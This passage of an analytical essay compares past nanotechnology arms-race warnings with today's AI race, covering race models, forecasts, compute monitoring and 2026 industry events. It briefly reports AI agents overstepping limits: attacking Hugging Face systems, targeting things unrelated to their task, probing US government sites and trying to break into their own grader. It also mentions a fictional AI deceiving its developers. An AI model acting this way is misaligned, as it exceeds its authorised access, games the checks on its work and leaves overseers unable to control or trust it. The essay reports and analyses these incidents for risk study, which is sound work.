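In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of "making it". He expected nanowar before 2015 and AI in 2020, and concluded that he could not be "picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". By the Singularity he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical forum post, reprints the message.

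This reasoning treats AI as the way out and barely considers that AI might be the disaster. A simple comparison shows how much depends on that. Let *q* be the chance that nanowar destroys humanity while people build AI slowly and carefully, *f* the chance that a rushed AI destroys humanity, and *c* the same chance for a careful one. If a rushed AI would arrive in time to prevent nanowar, rushing is better only when

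1 − *f* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)

Suppose *c* is 10 per cent. If *q* is 70 per cent, close to the gloomy 1999 estimate, the right-hand side is 0.27, and rushing is worthwhile even if the rushed AI has a 72 per cent chance of killing everyone. If *q* is only 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.855, and rushing is worthwhile only if *f* is below 14.5 per cent. A mistaken forecast about nanotechnology could therefore justify accepting an enormous risk from AI.

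By July 2000, Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that nanotechnology would arrive all at once. He suggested that engineers might have to assemble objects painstakingly and watch for errors. The first materials might cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, with the price falling tenfold every year or so and reaching a dollar a kilogram in about six to nine years. The argument for hurrying was weaker if nanotechnology arrived gradually, but he kept working on AI.

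Yudkowsky's larger change of mind was about AI itself. The Singularity Institute's introduction from October 2000, which the satirical post also reprints, gave the answer "Yes" to the question of whether its planned AI would be friendly to people. The institute expected this AI to arrive between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Over the next few years, Yudkowsky came to think that making such a machine safe was a hard problem he had not solved. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on the danger of AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković were editing. The book came out in 2008 and also had a chapter on nanotechnology by Phoenix and Treder.

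Nanotechnology stayed in Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument, but as something an AI might use. In the 1990s he had written that a small file of information from the future, describing the right protein, could "give us nanotechnology overnight". In his 2006 chapter, he imagined an AI that produces this information itself by working out how proteins fold. The AI then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and persuades or pays someone to mix the results. The mixture assembles itself into the first of a series of molecular machines.

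Some readers thought this weakened the case for AI risk. In *For FAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor considered programmable replicators less likely than AI at or above human level. An AI that also invents molecular nanotechnology is less likely still, even if the extra detail makes the story easier to picture. This is a good objection to treating the story as a forecast. But Yudkowsky needed only one example of how a program without hands could act on the world, and an AI might find other ways.

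### From active shields to differential development

Bostrom, a philosopher who later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published "Existential Risks" in 2002. He listed ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly from most to least likely. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He said he meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion.

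Bostrom took much of the first entry from the nanotechnology writers. The entry sets out Gubrud's argument, uses his terms "arms race instability" and "crisis instability", and cites his 1997 paper. Bostrom also used Drexler's idea of an active shield, and agreed that a destructive replicator would be easier to build than a defence against it. He had presented the work at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, and he thanked Gubrud, Freitas and Treder for comments. This is the best-documented link between the nanotechnology warnings and early work on existential risk.

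Bostrom proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He doubted that anyone could stop a technology for good, so he thought people should try to influence which ones came first. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology to be ready before many independent powers could use it to attack. Drexler had proposed the same sequence in 1986, and Bostrom turned it into a general rule.

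When Bostrom applied the rule to AI, he reached much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky. He wanted superintelligence to come early because he thought it "would help diminish other risks". For example, it could speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period between the first replicators and the first working shields. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. People would have to face the risks of superintelligence eventually, so he thought they might as well do so while it could still help with the other risks.

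Members of the Foresight Institute were still discussing around 2009 whether AI or nanotechnology would arrive first. Foresight's *Nanotech and AI* predicted real AI in about a decade and real nanotechnology a decade after that. It compared humanity to children lost in a forest full of wolves, for whom guns might do more harm than good, and expressed the hope that AI could give them an adult instead.

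Bostrom's argument about order works only if a superintelligence built early is not much more dangerous than one built later. If people need time to learn how to control it, hurrying leaves them less time to do so. The rule also assumes that someone can tell a protective technology from a dangerous one, but superintelligence was both on his list of dangers and his best example of protection. In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, he still wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, but gave much more weight to having time to prepare.

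### The leading force and the decisive lead

*Superintelligence* also introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let one actor dominate the world. This resembles Drexler's leading force, because in both, whoever gets a powerful technology first might be able to stop others from catching up. Bostrom certainly knew *Engines of Creation*, but nothing clearly shows that he took the idea from it. He could also have drawn on the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, or on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that machines designing better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

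The two ideas differ in who would hold the power. Drexler imagined a group of democracies using assemblers, so he worried about institutions and promises. In Bostrom's case the dominant actor might be the AI itself, acting on goals its makers never intended, and then better checks and balances in the government that built it would not help much.

Bostrom judged the size of a lead against the speed of the technology's development, much as Gubrud had. With Gubrud's self-copying machines, a head start mattered more the faster they doubled. Bostrom thought that if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, one project would probably be alone at the front, because rivals are seldom that close behind. If the change took decades, several projects would probably develop together. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States, which is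 a long lead if a technology matures in a week and a short one if it takes thirty years.

### A model in which the winner may cause the disaster

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) directly linked the intelligence explosion to arms races. Carl Shulman was then at the Singularity Institute, and Stuart Armstrong later joined Bostrom's institute. In 2013 they and Bostrom published "Racing to the Precipice", a mathematical model of several teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

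Each team in the model has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. If the team wins, its AI turns out well with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Safety takes effort, so the winner is the team with the highest ability after subtracting *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

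Suppose there are two teams, each knows how able the other is, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. That would be worth almost *s* − *d* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So the laggard will cut corners whenever

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > *d*/*e*

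The leader therefore chooses a safety level no higher than its lead divided by the level of enmity (*d*/*e*). If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum, 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40 per cent. If enmity is no greater than the lead, the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger. They were surprised to find that information also increases it. Teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, and the most when they know everyone's.

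That doesn't necessarily contradict Gubrud, who wanted rival states to monitor one another to confirm that nobody was building a huge arsenal. In the model, teams learn how close their rivals are, but they can't make a safety agreement or check that others are keeping it. A leader may hurry if it learns that a rival has nearly caught up, but may be able to slow down if it learns that the rival is keeping a promise.

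Bostrom had described Gubrud's argument eleven years before the model appeared, which makes some influence plausible. But Gubrud feared what one side's working weapons would do to the other, whereas in the model the winner's own machine goes wrong and harms everyone. That danger is closer to gray goo than to nanowar, except that in the model competition makes the accident more likely.

### A survey in Oxford

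In July 2008, Bostrom's institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, where Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked attendees to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives some of the median answers.

| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
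| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Respondents rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as the joint likeliest causes of extinction, each five times as likely as nuclear war. They also thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to kill everyone, so by then others besides Drexler's circle and CRN worried more about deliberate use than about gray goo. They gave AI the same chance of killing a billion people as of causing extinction. They seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone, whereas a nanotechnology war might leave survivors.

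The survey is useful evidence of what people in the field believed in 2008, but poor evidence about the risks themselves. It was informal, and everyone who answered had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, where they could hear talks on the same dangers. Some of them may have learned about nanotechnology weapons from the people whose warnings they were in effect judging. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously, citing the availability heuristic, which makes vivid events seem more likely, and a tendency to give higher estimates when a risk is broken into parts.

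Each respondent also had to combine several guesses into one number, including whether molecular manufacturing would arrive by 2100, whether states would use it to make weapons, and whether those weapons would kill everyone. A 5 per cent answer could mean a 50 per cent chance of the technology and a 10 per cent chance of extinction if it came, or the reverse. The medians do not show which the respondents had in mind.

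### Can one project outrun everyone else?

Later in 2008 Yudkowsky debated this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog they shared. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would use its excellent tools only to make better tools, until its costs fell so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing this. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains.

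Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. His laboratory produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it did not take over the economy. Other people copied and improved its ideas and got much of the benefit.

In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky looked for technologies that might escape this pattern, beginning with Drexler's assembler. Ordinary manufacturing depends on suppliers all over the world, but a machine that could make anything from raw materials, including copies of itself, would put the whole supply chain in one place. Its owner would need to trade much less, and so would have less reason to share.

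Yudkowsky thought that speeding up researchers would matter even more than speeding up factories. He imagined a state that could run human minds on computer chips and was one day ahead of its rivals. If nanotechnology already existed, the uploaded researchers might redesign their own hardware within hours and soon think a million times faster than people. The state could publish its methods, but it would then have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a way to run minds even faster. Gubrud had described the same fear among states with assemblers.

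Hanson replied with parts of "Dreams of Autarky", an essay he had written in 1999. He argued that futurists underestimate how much people depend on one another, because they imagine the future as a small tribe that makes everything it needs. His examples included self-sufficient space colonies, Drexler's factories and AI that suddenly outgrows the world. Besides controlling atoms, a nanofactory would have to manage its own waste, check the quality of its work and recover from errors, all without outside help. Similarly, a small AI project could take over only if progress in its own narrow area was enough without everyone else's advances.

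Hanson's other reply, "Total Tech Wars", was about how such beliefs affect people. Almost any new technology benefits some people more than others, so people can always describe it as a contest. If one side believes its rivals want total victory, it will refuse to share, suppress disagreement at home and devote everything to winning, which gives the rivals good reason to do the same. Hanson wrote that a total war exists exactly when a substantial group believes it does. He was reacting partly to Shulman, who had doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands.

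Yudkowsky answered that he was not trying to win a war for one group. He thought unlimited competition could be disastrous because in the long run it would favor whatever copied itself fastest, whether or not anyone valued the result. He thought a single power that could set limits might be better, depending on what it wanted. Hanson remained uneasy about anyone who expected to hold that much power and asked others to trust them.

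Hanson's essay on autarky is about whether a small group could get far ahead. His case is strong for manufacturing, since a machine that cannot make all of its own parts still depends on suppliers. It is less clearly right for AI, because a copied program takes its knowledge with it, and Yudkowsky expected AI to take over the research that a project would otherwise get from outside. Hanson's other reply, "Total Tech Wars", would apply even if he was wrong about autarky. Gubrud had also argued that fear of a decisive lead would be enough to start a race, but he saw the fear as a reason to build international controls, whereas Hanson wanted people to be slower to become afraid.

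Garfinkel later judged that Hanson's side of the debate fit the following decade better. Yudkowsky had imagined a small team with modest computers making a few deep discoveries in a basement. His main evidence was that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans do science, so he thought a small change in design could have a huge effect. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and accumulated content, and the AI systems of the 2010s needed enormous amounts of computing power and data.

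Garfinkel also notes that Yudkowsky, when Hanson pressed him, said that once an AI had developed nanotechnology, economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. That is about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours, close to the rate at which Drexler's factory would copy itself. If each unit of output took as much energy as it did in 1998, the new economy would need about three million times the power of the Sun. Output can grow faster than energy use, but hardly by that much, so even a superintelligence would probably have run into the same limit as Gubrud's largest arsenals.

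### Drexler's dissent

Drexler ended up in the same building as Bostrom at Oxford, where they disagreed about AI. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) said that for years people could discuss advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and "now it's the other way around". He had talked about AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write his ideas up, and he did so at length in a 2019 report with the same title as the talk.

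Drexler thought that people had pictured superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals because, before modern AI, humans were the only intelligent systems they could use as a model. By 2018 they could look at real AI systems, which came out of research and development and mostly performed particular tasks. He expected these AI services to become more capable and cover more kinds of work, until they could do everything people do, including developing new services. AI research is a set of tasks too, so AI could automate more and more of it. Progress would then speed up across a whole body of technology rather than through one machine rewriting itself.

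His example of a superintelligence with no goals in the world was a translation program. To translate perfectly, it might need more knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives than any person has, but it would still only turn one string of text into another. He also suggested training a separate system to predict what people would think of a proposed action, so that an AI making plans could first check them against those predictions.

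If AI is a collection of services, the worry is that the people using them, rather than the AI itself, might gain a decisive advantage. When asked whether big technology companies could be trusted to align AI, Drexler said he worried less about that than about "whether the organizations themselves are aligned with general goals". He chose war as a hard case for his own view. Commanders might use AI to fight at machine speed and to plan strategy better than any human, but he expected them to ask for options and make the final decisions themselves, because they would not want to give up power.

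An audience member asked Drexler whether a single general system would be more useful, and so more competitive, than separate services. Drexler agreed that people would want agents, such as self-driving cars, but thought most could have limited tasks and goals. That is less reassuring in an arms race, where a commander who takes time to choose among options may lose to one who lets a machine choose. Gubrud had expected military competition to speed up decisions until the people making them were overwhelmed.

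## Which premises of the nanotechnology argument hold for AI?

The warnings about molecular manufacturing rested on premises about a machine that nobody had built. People who warn of an AI race can check several of the same premises against working systems. AI clearly has the working products and funding that molecular manufacturing lacked. There is much weaker evidence that a small lead becomes a decisive one, which is the premise that would make a race most dangerous.

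| Premise | Molecular manufacturing | AI in December 2026 | Confidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology exists | No | Yes for capable AI, no for superintelligence | High |
| Each step pays for the next | No | Yes | High so far, lower for the next five years |
| Serious money and rival states are involved | Not for assemblers | Yes, though China's aims are disputed | High for the money, low for the aims |
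| It speeds its own development | Never tested | Yes, by an uncertain amount | Moderate |
| A small lead becomes decisive | Never tested | Not shown | Low |
| Rivals cannot observe each other's progress | Plausible, never tested | Partly true | Moderate |
| Racing crowds out safety | Never tested | Some pressure and some restraint | Low |

### A product that pays its way

Companies have sold general-purpose AI to the public since 2022, and it now does skilled work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's own software. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model can reliably finish alone. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could handle tasks of about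 four minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this length used to double every seven months and more recently doubled about every four. At the newer pace it grows about eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older one.

The premise is only partly true for AI, because warnings of an AI race are mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, which doesn't exist yet. But AI companies are improving something that already works, whereas Drexler's supporters were still looking for a first useful device. Gubrud expected a race to begin once assemblers seemed about five years away. Several heads of AI companies think superintelligence is closer than that, so by his rule a race could already have started.

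Each improvement also brings in money for the next one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, which together make a 15-fold increase. In 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year. The companies spend much of this money on computing power for better models.

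Investment far exceeds that revenue. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined total of roughly $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres and chips. That is about fourteen times what the NNI has received since 2001. Much of the AI spending is a bet on future customers, so a slump could interrupt it, but AI companies already have paying customers, which no nanofactory project ever had.

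Most of this competition is between companies, whereas Gubrud and Treder wrote almost entirely about states. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) describes a few lightly regulated firms in an outright race for market share and investors' money, and calls this a recipe for the worst outcomes. A commercial race can also make people hurry, but the loser goes out of business rather than losing a war.

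### Is China racing for the same thing?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known American case for racing in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He thought AI could plausibly match human researchers by 2027 and then automate its own development, leading to a superintelligence that would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. He also argued that a lead of a year or two, unlike a lead of two months, would leave time to slow down and deal with dangers. Drexler had wanted a long lead for the same reason in 1986.

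Anthropic similarly argues, in a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI, and says they hold "a substantial lead in compute" (computing power). Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 but has repeatedly changed the rules. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip previously barred from sale to China, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds.

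American supporters of molecular manufacturing talked about a race too, but they couldn't name a country that was building assemblers. The AI race has obvious rivals. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranking China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities".

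China's intentions are harder to establish. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese government race for superintelligence. He feared that American talk of one could bring it about, by making cooperation look naive and giving Beijing a reason to compete. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also criticises the story that whoever first gets to "something resembling AGI" wins. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, the term that Gubrud used in 1997.)

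Chinese policy gives Ó hÉigeartaigh some support. In August 2025, China's State Council published a plan that focuses on spreading AI through the economy and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027. But the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has said that his goal is AGI, and the government could fund both AGI and wider adoption. A secret state project would leave little public evidence. Chinese companies are clearly competing for the best models, but the evidence that the Chinese state is racing for a decisive advantage is much weaker.

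*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection, that being authoritarian is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. This is a fair reply to anyone who equates the two, but it does not answer Gubrud, whose argument does not depend on a government being aggressive.

### How much does AI speed up its own development?

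In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping build the next generation of AI. About four days later, his company, Anthropic, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

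The Chinese technology site IT Home describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its internal work in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the results on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task on this scale when it does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises.

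So Anthropic's models graded the work of Anthropic's models. Even if the grades are right, 26 per cent of the work is not 26 per cent of the progress. If AI does a share *f* of the work *k* times faster and does not help with the rest, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of everyone's time and now take none. Research would go only 35 per cent faster, because people would still have to do the other 74 per cent. If Claude also made another 64 per cent of the work 30 per cent faster, research would go about 1.7 times as fast as before. These numbers are only illustrative, but they fit the company's August risk report, in which, according to Benzinga, the company said that research was significantly faster with AI but probably not yet twice as fast.

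Measuring the speed-up from output is also difficult. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a case in which a researcher used to spend half their time coding and the other half on work that cannot be sped up or replaced. However fast the coding became, useful code output could at most double. A larger rise would mean either that some of the code was not needed or that the work was more flexible than assumed. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his model.

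Outside checks have not settled the matter. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. METR had much closer access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

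Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between what AI can do when a computer can check the answer and what it can do on open-ended problems. They had leading AI agents carry out research and write papers, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. But The Next Web reports that in an internal Anthropic test of choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by the following April. Both results could be right, because writing a good paper takes a good initial question and a long run of such choices.

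These figures can be compared with those in "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its fictional American company uses its own AI to make algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by early 2027. Anthropic's estimate of less than double in August 2026 is not far from that path, but it provides little evidence about the scenario's later steps, in which the speed-up reaches about fifty times.

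For molecular manufacturing, this was all theoretical, since no assembler ever helped build another. For AI, the effect is real, but nobody outside the companies knows its size to within a factor of two. Nobody, including the companies, knows whether it will keep growing or be slowed by work that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips.

### What would a short lead be worth?

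Gubrud's arithmetic of head starts helps show why self-acceleration matters so much. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, a rival seven months behind can handle tasks about 30 per cent as long as the leader's. If AI research sped up enough to cut the doubling time to one month, a rival seven months behind could handle tasks only 1/128 as long.

That assumes the rival stays seven months behind, and copying makes this unlikely. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and spies can steal a finished model, which is only a large file. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation mainly helps a follower catch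 up, since the best model it can train on is the leader's public one. A leader that kept its strongest model to itself would be harder to copy, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

Hanson argued in 2008 that innovations usually leak before their inventor can become dominant, and the seven-month gap suggests he has been largely right about AI so far. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available. Drexler designed his sealed laboratories to prevent the same kind of copying.

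A lead in AI models also has to translate into military power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in a model becomes military domination, and why factories, energy, minerals and alliances should then stop mattering. Molecular manufacturing was supposed to make the weapons itself, whereas an AI still needs someone to build the drones.

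*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that organisations adopt AI far more slowly than laboratories improve it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were calling AI transformative and taking the automation of AI research seriously, but they still expected the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. If they are right, an army with slightly worse models but better-trained soldiers could win. Cyberattacks may be an exception because they need no factories. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved group of AI agents could take over enough computers to control much of the internet.

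A state with a clear lead in AI would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons, as the leader in Gubrud's nanotechnology race would have. Superintelligence might make it possible to disable them all, but nobody has shown how. The claim that a small lead would be decisive is therefore about as speculative for AI as it was for assemblers.

Fear of such a lead may be enough to cause conflict. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any major power that saw a rival approaching a monopoly on superintelligence would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutually assured destruction, and expect it to deter anyone from seeking such a monopoly. They oppose a crash American programme to build superintelligence because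 China would notice it and might attack it.

One important weakness of the analogy is that nuclear deterrence threatens a state that has already attacked, while this scheme threatens a state that is getting ahead. Each government has to judge when a rival's progress has gone too far and act before the rival's AI makes sabotage impossible. That would create the temptation to strike first that Gubrud called crisis instability. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on clearer limits and to keep data centres away from cities, which might help. Their scheme also depends on each side knowing fairly well what the other is doing.

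### Data centres are easier to find than assemblers

AI is much easier to monitor than molecular manufacturing would have been. A nanofactory could have fit on a desk, and by Phoenix's energy figures a country could have built a large arsenal in a year with a steady 34 megawatts. The biggest AI data centres now under construction need a gigawatt or more, about thirty times as much. They take up whole industrial sites, and Epoch AI tracks many of them using satellite photographs and building permits. Chip production also has bottlenecks. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features.

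Individual chips are much easier to hide. In December 2025 American prosecutors said they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. But a smuggler who wants to train a leading model has to gather a great many chips in one place, or in a few connected ones, and power and cool them.

A count of a country's chips measures how much computing it could do, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, since the same building can do both. The count also can't reveal whether researchers have found a method that needs a tenth of the computing power. Treder had the same worry about nanofactories. Anthropic begins the post on its measurements by acknowledging that the world can't see what is happening inside AI laboratories. The company told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information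 that could help other developers go faster, so competition also keeps that information from the public.

Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, with access much like an employee's. They would check safety practices and report incidents, as bank supervisors do in some countries. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. The arrangement resembles Gubrud's voluntary transparency, except that it covers companies in democracies first and leaves China for later.

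Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to that order, and argues that the United Nations should start work on verification that includes rivals, drawing on experience from arms control, before the next big jump in ability. Any company would find inspectors from a rival state far harder to accept than METR. The US and Chinese governments have made a small start. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

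### Does racing crowd out safety?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model predicts that teams will cut back on safety when rivals are close. This prediction was partly tested in autumn 2026, when OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models while its competitors carried on.

In the summer, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the incident as a reason for new safeguards and a slower pace, along with early evidence that a coming model might cross the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

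On 25 September OpenAI disclosed further incidents, in which its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites, and within hours it announced the pause in training, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). In one case the agents found digital keys that gave access to Department of Education data, but they collected only public information. NTB's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected to need more. Three days later OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

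Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* questioned whether OpenAI was willing to give its competitors time, and suspected that publicity was part of the motive. OpenAI was also under political pressure, with AI executives due to meet President Trump that week.

An AI company loses fairly little ground by pausing briefly. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a company that stops for two weeks falls about 8 per cent behind a rival that keeps working. With Gubrud's fifteen-minute doubling time, two weeks would allow more than a thousand doublings, and no government could risk such a pause. OpenAI's decision therefore shows that a leading company will risk losing some ground for safety when it has just been embarrassed, but not that it would give up a six-month lead.

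The division of computing power is harder to interpret. KSL reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic says the figures are low because it counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. Safety research also often needs less computing power than training a large model. Without knowing what share Anthropic would give to safety if it had no competitors, we can't conclude from the 6 per cent figure that racing reduces safety work, although most of the computing power did go to other research.

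Amodei thinks competition can help as well as harm. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work for practices that are cheap and easy to see. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race down, and doubts that the industry should be left to regulate itself.

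By November Amodei wanted laws with speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* had already reported that Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, if others could verify it. But Amodei rejected a general pause as unworkable and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In his view, rivalry with China limits how far AI development can be slowed for safety, as the 2013 model would predict.

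The plot of "AI 2027" depends on that limit. Late in 2027 its fictional company finds signs that its best model is deceiving it, while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In one ending the company carries on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other it uses some of its lead to slow down and build a model it can understand. OpenAI had an easier choice in September 2026, because the head of its main American competitor had just called for everyone to slow down.

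## How much should the failed forecasts count against AI race warnings?

A race warning claims that a technology will exist by some date and that rivalry over it would probably end in a disastrous war. Molecular manufacturing stalled, so only the first claim was tested.

Suppose that in 2003 someone estimated a 60 per cent chance that nanofactories would arrive by 2020, and a 20 per cent chance of war if they did. Multiplying the two gives a 12 per cent risk of such a war by 2020. By 2021 that person would know that neither the nanofactories nor the war had come, but would have learned almost nothing about whether the 20 per cent estimate was right.

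The two claims are partly linked, because the optimism about chemistry behind the missed dates may also lie behind Gubrud's fifteen-minute doubling time. A head start would matter less if the machines doubled more slowly, so the 20 per cent should come down a little. But slow chemistry does not affect his account of how rivals behave when they fear a surprise attack.

### What a missed date says about the forecaster

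Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a failure should lower someone's trust in a forecaster. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a group is reliable about new technology. Suppose also that forecasts like the group's fail 30 per cent of the time when the forecasters are reliable and 90 per cent of the time when they are not. After one failure, the chance that the group is reliable is

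(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

Unreliable forecasters are three times as likely as reliable ones to make a forecast that fails, so the failure lowers the chance that the group is reliable from one in two to one in four.

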